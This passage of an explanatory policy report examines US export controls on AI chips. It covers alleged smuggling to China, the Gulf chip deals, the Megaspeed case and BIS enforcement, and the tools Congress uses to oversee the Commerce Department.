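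At the $30,000 per chip assumed in the Abu Dhabi example, $160 million would buy about 5,300 H200s and $2 billion would buy about 67,000. The numbers would be lower if the money also paid for the rest of the servers.

These figures don't measure how many chips reach China in total. Prosecutors count only what investigators find, so the number of cases can rise because smuggling has grown or because investigators are working harder. Some of the accusations may also fail in court.

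Trade figures don't separate smuggled chips from legitimate orders. The think tank FDD (2026) reported that orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, had surged over the previous year. But the region was also having a data-centre boom, so a large part of the increase was probably legitimate. Estimating smuggling from these figures requires guessing how large that part was, and a small change in the guess changes the estimate a lot.

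China was getting around chip restrictions before the deals. Huawei's front company obtained its chip dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025, when the Biden administration was still preparing the AI Diffusion Rule, Axios (2025) reported that China had got around earlier restrictions through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services. The deals and the lack of a rule could have made the problem worse.

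Demand is likely to continue as long as China is short of good chips. The House Select Committee on China argues that this shortage makes China depend on foreign cloud computing. An April 2026 report by the committee described smuggling networks, shell companies and remote access as ways around the controls, according to MLex's *US House committee warns China maintains pathways to procure AI chips* (2026).

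### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can benefit from chips that never enter China, for example by owning a subsidiary that runs a data centre in another country. The United States has required a licence for chip sales to such subsidiaries since 2023, but for a year after May 2025 exporters could not be sure that BIS was still enforcing the requirement.

That year is the best evidence for the loophole argument. FDD wrote that Commerce's silence had created a loophole for American companies selling abroad, although it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. When BIS issued its guidance, Moolenaar said in a statement from the House Select Committee on China that the administration was right to "close this loophole".

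Even companies that wanted to obey the law were unsure which chip rules applied. In June 2025, Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said some members did not know whether the 2022 and 2023 rules still applied, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Others had heard that they could still use licence exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule.

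An American company could sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without any deal between the United States and Malaysia. The gap arose because BIS dropped one rule without explaining which older requirements still applied. Two pages of guidance in May 2025 might have prevented it.

It is also unclear how much harm the uncertainty did. In his letter to Kessler about chip factories, Moolenaar (2026), who chairs the committee that investigates these matters, also asked whether BIS had found any diversion resulting from the similar uncertainty there. More than a year after the announcement, he still did not know, and he requested a briefing by 31 August.

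BIS has also left a gap by suspending a rule it had published. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for a company on the Entity List to buy through a subsidiary. About six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

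### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent computing power in someone else's data centre. They have allegedly used this route to reach restricted American chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Until November 2026 this was often legal, because BIS did not treat remote access as an export.

The gap was in the general rules, which weakens the loophole argument. In the UAE, the private licences limited Chinese customers, so someone worried about remote access would have preferred them to the published rule that took their place.

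The November rule is much stricter. A data centre that was already above its threshold has 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that it may lose access to further chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them an equal threat.

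BIS presumably set that deadline because it thought some data centres were renting out chips on this scale. The applications should also give it a much better idea of how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. Operators must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but a customer that hides its Chinese parent well could still pass the check.

### How many chips did the deals add?

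Bloomberg Law's *Trump Rush to Cut AI Gulf Deals Opens Rift With China Hawks* (May 2025) reported that shipments to the UAE could exceed a million chips, mostly for projects that American companies owned or took part in. A million chips is more than ten times the number of H200s that $2 billion would buy in the calculation above.

Much less existed by December 2026, when G42's data-centre company was only starting to commission the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. The deals therefore cannot explain much of the smuggling prosecutors have alleged so far. They could matter a great deal later, especially since the UAE rule has no quantity limit.

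In Southeast Asia, AI chip supply grew without comparable deals. Four of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out for their diversion risk in November 2026 are in that region, and none is in the Gulf. This is only weak evidence that chips are safer in the Gulf. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the UAE already needed a licence or a place on BIS's approved list, so BIS had less reason to single out those countries.

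The case against the Gulf states rests mostly on their ties to China. Chow reported that American spy agencies had warned that technology could reach China through G42, though G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military. The UAE and China are close economic partners and have military ties. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that the Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets". These are good reasons to demand strong safeguards, but they do not show that any chips have gone missing.

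### Who can check the safeguards?

Critics are right that the public cannot check the terms of these deals. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed crucial terms and perhaps had not decided them. Congress could not check them either. When Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, objected that there were no "guardrails or meaningful concessions" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025). Outsiders cannot tell whether he was right without the text of the licences.

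BIS, by contrast, wrote the conditions, can demand records and can ask to visit. It does not need a general rule to do any of this. Its agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, when BIS did not require a licence for most chip sales there.

Without a licence requirement, BIS loses the chance to review a sale before the chips leave, so it may learn about a suspicious buyer only after the chips have arrived.

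### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that worked with Nvidia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing and has said it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

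The case drew wide attention only in November 2026. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) describes the events that followed and the questions they raised about the Commerce Department.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an inquiry into Megaspeed | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
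| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview Alice Huang | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Department of Commerce and Department of Justice |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns | Mollman |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List, and Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang | Mollman |

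BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, several with Megaspeed in their names. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not find that any diversion had taken place.

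Singapore's police also found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country. Investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee dated 3 December, Huang (2026) said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so.

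### A missing rule or slow enforcement?

The dates make it hard to blame the Megaspeed case on the lack of a rule. Commerce was already suspicious in 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed. Companies would not have had to comply with that rule until 15 May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. If the rule had taken effect on time, it would have applied to Nvidia's own sales to Megaspeed for a few weeks at most.

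The AI Diffusion Rule might have made more difference to other sellers. Nvidia's list is a company policy, so a reseller with chips in stock could have ignored it, but under the rule that reseller would have needed a licence or an exception to supply Megaspeed. It is unclear whether anyone supplied Megaspeed after June 2025.

But BIS could already have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have covered every seller. A listing requires neither a general rule on AI chips nor proof of a crime. BIS waited 17 months after the inspection to list the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that his department, State and Defense had urged Commerce for months to do so. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Mollman's magazine, *Newsweek*, that BIS should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began.

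Commerce may have had reasons to wait. EconoTimes reported that Commerce paused its inquiry after a request from the Justice Department, and prosecutors may not want another agency to act publicly while they gather evidence. But secrecy cannot have been much of a concern, because Megaspeed had known it was under suspicion since American agents came to inspect it.

Trade policy may also explain the delay. According to Legis1, a political news service, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List for eight months by July 2026, and critics in both parties saw this as a sign that diplomacy with Beijing had taken priority over enforcement. The pause began around when BIS suspended its rule on affiliates as part of a trade truce with China. But this would explain only the last year of the delay, because BIS had about five months between the inspection and the pause to list Megaspeed.

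Whatever the reason, BIS acted within two weeks of Jensen Huang's resignation. It needed no change in the law to list the company. Slow enforcement is therefore a better explanation than a missing rule, although it is not yet known whether Megaspeed did what officials suspect. Senators were due to question Lutnick on 17 December about the delay.

### Are large sites easier to guard?

Defenders of the Gulf deals can argue that a huge data centre is a bad place to steal chips from. Its location is known, its owner has spent billions of dollars on it, and an inspector can compare the servers in the racks with the delivery records. Smugglers would presumably find it easier to use a small company that can disappear after one order. G42 has said it has the procedures to own the most advanced chips and house them safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

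This is a good safeguard against smuggling but a weaker one against remote access, because a server looks the same whether its user is in Dubai or Shenzhen. To find out who is using the chips, an inspector would need the customer records and a way to verify the customers' identities. The public may also learn little from a visit. Neither government has published what the officers found at Megaspeed in June 2025.

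Supporters can also point out that neither the Megaspeed listing nor the multi-billion-dollar server case concerns the Gulf. This is some evidence in their favor, but most of the capacity planned there has not been built yet, so a clean record in 2026 would be a poor guide to a campus with a million chips in 2030.

### Would buyers turn to China?

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule expected it to push middle-tier countries towards Chinese AI infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The National reported that Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied on similar grounds. If these critics are right, a strict rule could keep American chips from unauthorised users while helping Huawei find customers.

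This is less likely for now because China cannot make enough frontier chips for itself and would struggle to equip a 5-gigawatt campus abroad. That could change as its factories improve, and countries that need only weaker chips may be able to buy them from China sooner.

The argument is also stronger against caps and refusals than against security conditions. G42 and Humain accepted reporting requirements to get American chips. A buyer might well choose Huawei if Washington refused to sell to it, but it is much less likely to do so just to avoid filing quarterly reports.

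### How much can BIS enforce?

Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Much of the rest of the work falls to BIS. Kessler, who heads the agency, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than they could handle.

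The administration asked Congress for a large increase for 2027:

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The budget request also included $11.7 million and 38 more positions for the licensing unit, partly to hire engineers who can work out whether a product needs a licence. In total, the request would raise BIS's budget by $215 million to $450 million, according to Legis1.

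Even 65 officials abroad would be few for the number of data centres now under construction, since chips are only part of their work. Medill on the Hill (2025) reported that witnesses at a House Foreign Affairs hearing in November 2025 also complained of weak enforcement and too few staff, though they were discussing chipmaking equipment.

Kessler defends his record by saying that BIS now punishes companies much harder. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three settlements he named concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and micro-electronics and automotive software. They may well frighten other exporters, but they are not evidence that BIS has become better at finding smuggled AI chips.

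The published rules already allowed BIS to act in the Megaspeed case, which partly supports the view that staff matter more than rules. But more staff might not have helped. By June 2025, BIS had found the company, requested the records and inspected the site, but it lacked a decision by senior officials.

For less prominent buyers, a rule and a larger BIS staff would probably work best together. A rule can make exporters and data centres do some of the checking and report what they find, so BIS doesn't have to find every suspicious buyer itself. The chip inventories in the AI Diffusion Rule were one example. But BIS still needs staff to read the reports and visit the sites that look wrong.

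The November rule will add to that work, because sellers now need licences for many more customers in five countries. BIS is trying to get foreign governments to share it. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the US export-control system.

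## What have Republicans and Democrats asked for?

Within about six weeks of Trump's Gulf trip in May 2025, senior members of both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the deals. Leading Senate Democrats urged him to reconsider them. The Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China praised the UAE deal and proposed conditions for such agreements. Both sides wanted several of the same safeguards. In 2026 members asked more about what Commerce had decided and how, and Democrats asked whether the Trump family's business with the UAE had influenced its decisions.

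### Two letters about the Gulf

Eight Senate Democrats (2025), among them Elizabeth Warren and the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 19 May. They worried most about China. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built ties with Chinese military universities. The senators feared that the Chinese military could train models in Gulf data centres.

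They also argued that American start-ups would lose out. Nvidia had a backlog of Blackwell orders until the end of 2025, so supplying the Gulf would probably make American customers wait. BIS later accepted a version of this argument in its H200 rule but not in its UAE rule.

The senators wanted safeguards to protect human rights and prevent the resale of chips to Russia and China, but they did not say what those safeguards should be. That left Lutnick with little to act on short of abandoning the deals.

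John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), sent Lutnick something much more specific on 27 June. He thought the UAE deal could strengthen American dominance in technology if it came with the right protections. He shared the Democrats' worry about China and added that partners should not become independent centres of frontier AI, which could limit American options. He made eight recommendations:

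1. Use access to chips to obtain investment and help with supply chains. Rich partners such as the UAE could match their spending at home dollar for dollar in the United States.
2. Require advanced chips to report their location.
3. Limit the share of computing power that American cloud companies keep abroad and that any one partner hosts.
4. Set caps in computing power instead of numbers of chips.
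5. Keep Chinese chips and equipment out of data centres that use American technology, and bar Chinese companies and nationals from using those data centres, in person or remotely.
6. Set strict security standards for overseas sites, including tamper-evident cameras.
7. Train all frontier models in the United States and keep their weights under American control.
8. Require partners to refuse Chinese military bases, adopt export controls equivalent to American ones and screen investments. Emirati funds should not invest in Chinese AI or chip companies.

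Under the second recommendation, a chip would report its city or state. If someone tampered with the chip or diverted it to China, the manufacturer would have to tell Commerce. BIS could then learn about a missing chip without sending an inspector. But location reports don't show who is using a chip over the internet, so Moolenaar also needed the ban on Chinese users. That ban is stricter than any rule BIS has published. Even the November 2026 rule on remote access lets a data centre rent some computing power to Chinese companies.

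### Half at home

Moolenaar's third recommendation is to set two limits. No American cloud company should have more than 49 percent of its advanced computing power overseas, and no single "non-treaty ally" (a friendly country without a US defence treaty) should host more than 10 percent of the world's computing power for training frontier models.

A cloud company that owns 1 million H200s could keep 490,000 abroad. To add another 49,000 abroad, it would have to add 51,000 at home. This limit doesn't apply to chips that foreign companies own, so it would not have restricted the November 2025 sales to G42 and Humain. The 10 percent limit would cover those chips if they were used for frontier training, because it counts everything in a country regardless of the owner.

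The 10 percent limit would be harder to enforce because companies can use the same chips for training and inference, and BIS would have to estimate worldwide training capacity, including China's. The limit also fits awkwardly with the seventh recommendation, because no partner would host frontier training if all of it took place in the United States. Moolenaar may have meant the limit as a fallback, or as a limit on chips that could be used for training.

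Others wanted about half of the computing power to stay in the United States. On 31 July, Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, asked for incentives for companies to keep most of their frontier-training infrastructure there. Lutnick himself wanted more than half of the world's AI computing power to be in the country, according to a second Moolenaar letter from 25 August (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

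These targets could give different results. If American cloud companies owned 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and kept 51 percent of their share in the United States, they would meet Moolenaar's limit. But unless other companies also built there, the United States would have only about 41 percent of the world total, and Lutnick would miss his goal.

### How large is a cap of 500,000 chips?

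Moolenaar pointed out that the reported limit of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE would allow more computing power over time, because chips keep getting more powerful. For example, if each generation were twice as powerful as the one before, the same number of chips would provide twice the computing power with each new generation.

| Chip | Power of 500,000 chips, measured in H200s | Chips allowed under a cap equal to 500,000 H200s |
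|---|---|---|
| H200 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| One generation later | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Two generations later | 2 million | 125,000 |
| Three generations later | 4 million | 62,500 |

The difference adds up because the reported limit is annual. If a new generation of chips arrived every year, the UAE could import the equivalent of 7.5 million H200s over four years, compared with 2 million under a fixed cap on computing power.

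A cap on computing power can also become outdated, in the opposite direction. As AI developers everywhere use more computing power, a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total, and the UAE would soon ask for more. A cap measured in processing performance would also leave out memory bandwidth.

In his August letter, Moolenaar applied the same idea to China. He proposed selling it chips only slightly better than the best it could mass-produce, and capping its total computing power, including Chinese-made chips, at 10 percent of America's. The cap that BIS chose in January 2026 was much looser and did not count Chinese production.

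### What should replace the AI Diffusion Rule?

In April 2025, before the Gulf deals, seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Republican Lawmakers Urge Reversal of Biden’s AI Export Controls* (2025). They did not all want the same thing afterwards.

In a letter of 17 July, Rep. Mark Alford and seven other House Republicans rejected any return to "tiers and caps" (Rep. Mark Alford's office, 2025). They wanted know-your-customer checks and security controls for technology designed to train frontier models, and free export of other American technology. This would be simpler for exporters than the Diffusion Rule. But Commerce would have to decide which sales count as frontier training, which is difficult because an H200 can be used for frontier training or other work, and a large group of ordinary chips may be enough to train a powerful model.

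Moolenaar also welcomed the end of the Diffusion Rule, but he proposed his own caps. His 49 percent limit resembles the rule's limits on where American cloud companies could put their computing power. His position on caps was closer to Warren's than to Alford's.

Warren and Rounds agreed with critics that the Diffusion Rule was complicated and burdensome, but they wanted its replacement to impose strong security requirements on overseas data centres and discourage companies from moving abroad. They compared AI with chip manufacturing, where the American share of world production had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. The comparison gives an economic reason to keep data centres in the United States, but an American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi may still be quite secure.

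Alford's group, Moolenaar, and Warren and Rounds all wanted security requirements for foreign sites where frontier models could be trained, and none of them argued that private deals were enough.

### The chip factories and Megaspeed

Republicans and Democrats agreed most clearly in the summer of 2026, on the gap BIS left in chip factories' customer checks when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren raised the gap with Kessler, the head of BIS, in a letter dated 17 July, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published six days later.

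Moolenaar raised the same problem more politely on 6 August and thanked Kessler for the May guidance on Chinese subsidiaries. Warren blamed Kessler's "mismanagement" and demanded documents under ECRA. That law requires Commerce to give certain information to a committee's chairman or senior minority member on request. She asked for any letters or advisory opinions telling companies whether they needed licences, which could show whether BIS had privately given different companies different answers.

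She had also noticed that BIS first published its June guidance under a file name containing "fdd", the initials of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, and later renamed the file. The guidance did not address the gap. The file name suggests that officials had at least considered addressing it, but doesn't show why they didn't.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, focused on smuggling. On 13 October 2025, Cotton (2025) asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. In a second letter, on 30 October, Cotton (2025) suggested trying out anti-diversion software on chips sent to Malaysia, with faster customs clearance for chips that had it. Faster clearance would give buyers a reason to accept the software, whereas Moolenaar wanted to require location reports.

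Members of both parties also had doubts about charging companies for access to China. In August 2025 Moolenaar questioned the legal basis for the government's cut of H20 sales, according to Axios (2025). In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an inquiry into the H200 tariff, which they called an apparently unconstitutional export tax (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

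### Asking for the UAE agreements

Democrats sent two letters in response to the July 2026 rule that let G42 receive chips without a licence. In the first (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren wrote on 5 August that the UAE was the only country in Group A:5 outside all the multilateral export-control regimes. Members of these regimes coordinate controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and other sensitive technology. She asked what analysis Commerce had done, and cited press reports that its staff had warned about chips being diverted to China.

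Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, wrote to Lutnick two weeks later. They asked whether State, Defense and Energy had approved the change, and what the UAE had done to justify it (Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, 2026). Finally, they requested the text of any agreements or memoranda with the UAE on export controls or diversion, which would include the document Lutnick signed in May 2025 if it deals with those subjects. They set a deadline of 2 September.

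The two members overstated the change in one respect. They wrote that countries in Groups D:3 and D:4 face US arms embargoes, but the group for embargoed countries is D:5.

Meeks could have strengthened his request for the texts by writing to the secretary of state under the Case-Zablocki Act. He addressed this letter to the commerce secretary and did not mention the Act.

### The World Liberty Financial allegations

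Democrats also asked why the administration had favoured the UAE. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an Emirati-backed firm agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. Members of the Trump family founded the cryptocurrency company with Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Jaramillo reports in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* that the Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. The buyers worked for Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who also chairs G42. About $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities.

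In a second transaction, MGX, another of Sheikh Tahnoon's firms, used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty announced the investment shortly before the White House agreed to the UAE chip deal. The Hill cited New York Times reporting that Witkoff worked on the chip deal while his family's business was seeking the investment. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, also took part in the chip talks and had an ethics waiver.

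The White House denied any conflict of interest. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets were in a trust that his children managed. The White House counsel said Witkoff did not take part in official matters that could affect his finances and had divested from World Liberty. A World Liberty spokesman confirmed the investment but called any connection to chip policy "100% false", Jaramillo reported. Trump said he had not known about the investment, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment* (2026).

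These answers are incomplete. A trust run by Trump's children stops him from managing the assets but not necessarily from profiting from them. The White House said in September 2025 that Witkoff still held his stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025), so he had not divested when the governments announced the chip deal in May 2025.

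But the timing does not prove that the money influenced the decision. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day, although the World Liberty stake was Emirati. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate Democrats alleged that Saudi funds had also bought Trump family cryptocurrencies. Only the UAE got the July 2026 upgrade, but its support for the American war in Iran may explain that. Warren's August letter cites a Wall Street Journal article whose headline attributes the UAE's chips to that support.

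### Requests to the inspectors general

In September 2025, Warren and Elissa Slotkin asked the State and Commerce inspectors general, and the government's ethics office, to investigate Witkoff and Sacks. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs who can examine their department's records without a committee vote, which makes them useful to a minority party.

The State Department's inspector general confirmed in December that the office was evaluating the request, according to Chalfant (2025) in *Sacks, Witkoff could face ethics probe over UAE deals*. Middle East Eye's *State Department watchdog asked to investigate senior Trump officials* reported that the inspector general's letter appeared to be a standard response that did not commit the office to an investigation.

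Fifteen House Democrats sent a more detailed request to Commerce's acting inspector general on 11 February 2026. They asked whether Sheikh Tahnoon's investment had influenced the licences, whether the decision came from the White House or Commerce, whether other departments had objected, and whether BIS had sent those departments the applications in good time (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Answers to the last two questions would be useful even if nobody acted for personal gain, because they would show whether officials had properly considered the risk of diversion.

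Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Kessler at the House hearing in July 2026 whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler testified that he had not. He did not answer whether Lutnick had, according to her office's *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026).

### Which letters got results?

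| Letter | Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Republican senators, April 2025 | Withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS announced a month later that it would not enforce it |
| Eight Senate Democrats, May 2025 | Reconsider the Gulf deals | Commerce went ahead |
| Moolenaar, June 2025 | Eight safeguards | Commerce adopted some in part |
| Alford and colleagues, July 2025 | A quick replacement rule | No general replacement |
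| Warren and Rounds, July 2025 | Keep training in the United States and secure foreign sites | BIS did not restore these provisions |
| Cotton, October 2025 | Investigate Megaspeed | BIS listed the company in November 2026 |
| House Democrats, February 2026 | An inspector general's review | Unclear whether one began |
| Warren, July 2026, and Moolenaar, August 2026 | Close the gap for chip factories | Unclear whether Warren got her documents or Moolenaar his briefing |
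| Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, August 2026 | The texts of UAE agreements | Unclear whether Lutnick replied |

The senators who asked for the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal got the clearest result, but many other people also objected to the rule.

Commerce followed Moolenaar's advice most closely in its UAE licences, which set limits measured in computing power and restricted Chinese companies' remote access. The July 2026 rule dropped both protections for G42, though BIS later restored some control over remote access. BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, the opposite of what Moolenaar wanted. No published rule contains his 49 or 10 percent limits.

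In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told Commerce to "explore" using location verification features, as Cotton noted in his letter about Malaysia. That fell well short of the requirement Moolenaar had proposed, and members of both parties have tried to impose one by law.

A Commerce spokesperson told Alford's group that officials looked forward to continuing to work with Congress (Mueller, 2025, *Republicans urge Commerce to finalize AI policy*). Lutnick said on 23 July 2025 that the replacement was still in progress, Export Compliance Daily reported, but a year later Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned one.

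Cotton says he got no reply. "Perhaps he should have responded to my many letters", he said of Lutnick in November 2026, according to Faisal's *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips* (2026). Commerce had already opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected the company four months before Cotton asked for an investigation. Officials may have wanted to protect the criminal case, but they could have privately briefed Cotton, who chairs the Intelligence Committee. Lutnick did not agree to testify about Nvidia until 3 December 2026, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

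## What can congressional committees find out?

The Commerce Department can ignore a letter from a member of Congress. A subpoena, which orders someone to testify or hand over documents, is harder to ignore, but the majority party controls subpoenas. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) entitles a committee's senior minority member to see licence files without a subpoena.

Committees relied mostly on letters until the Megaspeed case drew wide attention in November 2026. In the first two days of December, House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive and its top lawyer for more than 20 hours. They learned how BIS had negotiated the conditions on H200 sales to China, information they had not obtained through letters.

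### From letters to contempt

Any member can write a letter or ask for a briefing, where officials meet members or their staff, often in private. Moolenaar asked Kessler for a briefing on the chip factories' customer checks. Officials choose what to bring, and usually nobody publishes a record.

At a public hearing, witnesses answer on the record. The chair decides whether to hold one and whom to invite, but under the Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee*, the minority can call at least one witness, and another if the chair picks more than two. Each member normally gets five minutes for questions, and a practised witness can use up much of that with one long answer.

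A transcribed interview takes place behind closed doors and can last all day, so members can keep returning to a point. Witnesses attend voluntarily. If one refuses, the committee can demand a deposition, which is similar but compulsory. The chairs of nearly all the House's permanent committees can take depositions after consulting the senior minority member, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025).

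The chairman of the Select Committee on China can issue a subpoena without a vote. Members of the Senate Banking Committee voted to authorise one for Lutnick. A minority member of either committee can request a subpoena but cannot issue one.

If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold that person in contempt. This can lead to a prison sentence of up to a year, but federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and they work for the president. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, went to prison in 2024 for contempt of Congress. But when the House held Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, in contempt in 2019 for withholding documents about the census, the Justice Department declined to prosecute him.

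Congress can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but the law that lets the Senate do this mostly excludes officials acting for the executive branch. A Senate subpoena is therefore a more serious threat to Nvidia's directors than to Lutnick, although a cabinet secretary who defied one would suffer politically.

A 1928 law gives any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, a right to information they request from an agency on matters within the committee's jurisdiction. The House now requires the Oversight chairman to be one of the seven, so the minority there can't use the law alone. House Democrats sued under the law for records about Trump's Washington hotel. They dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, so it is still unclear whether members can enforce such a request in court.

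| Tool | Who controls it | What the minority can do | Use in the chip inquiries by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Write one | Members of both parties wrote to Commerce |
| Briefing | The department, which can decline | Ask for one | Moolenaar asked for one |
| Hearing | The chair | Call a witness and ask questions | Jensen Huang testified in the Senate |
| Transcribed interview | The chair | Ask questions, if the chair agrees | House members interviewed Huang and Nvidia's general counsel |
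| Subpoena | The chair or a committee majority | Ask for one | Senate Banking authorised one for Lutnick |
| Contempt | A majority of the full House or Senate | Vote | Neither chamber had held anyone in contempt |
| Department's budget | Both chambers, normally with the president's signature | Vote and negotiate | A senator threatened to withhold money |

### Who can see a licence?

Commerce keeps licence conditions private because ECRA requires it to. The Act's confidentiality provision, section 1761(h), is part of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* and covers licence applications, licences, advisory opinions and evidence from investigations. It also covers information Commerce obtains in connection with an international agreement, which could include much of what the UAE has told the department about security.

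Commerce must withhold this information even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Secretary Lutnick could therefore publish the security conditions on G42's chips without a new law.

Commerce has applied this kind of secrecy broadly. In a court case published by Justia, which arose under the previous export law, it had refused even to name licence holders, arguing that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal something useful to competitors.

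Congress has much better access. Section 1761(h) does not authorise Commerce to withhold anything from Congress or GAO. Information that Commerce obtains under ECRA or the EAR "shall be made available" to a committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if its chairman or senior minority member asks for it.

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, could use this to ask for G42's November 2025 licence and every report G42 has filed under it, without needing any Republican votes. She could then check whether BIS had dropped any conditions and whether the reports had arrived on time. But she could not publish anything a company had submitted in confidence, even to show the public why a safeguard was weak, unless the full committee decided that keeping it secret was against the national interest.

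The provision has other weaknesses:

- It sets no deadline and no penalty for ignoring a request.
- It clearly covers what companies send to Commerce, and it lists licences among the information concerned. It is less clear about the department's own emails and memos, which are what a committee would need to find out why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed.
- It does not define "appropriate jurisdiction". Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs surely qualify, because ECRA names them as the committees that must get advance notice of changes to the EAR. The Select Committee's position is less certain.

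Little public evidence shows how well this works. In early December, it was still unclear whether Warren's July 2026 request under ECRA had produced any documents. GAO's access has had more visible results, including its finding that BIS had removed agreed conditions from licences.

ECRA's licensing section also provides for a report that congressional committees do not have to request. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a customs-information website, the report must give the applicant, end user, value and decision for each application it covers, and the results of any end-use checks. Congress aimed this requirement mainly at listed companies in countries such as China, so the report probably won't reveal much about the Gulf.

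### A committee that cannot pass a bill

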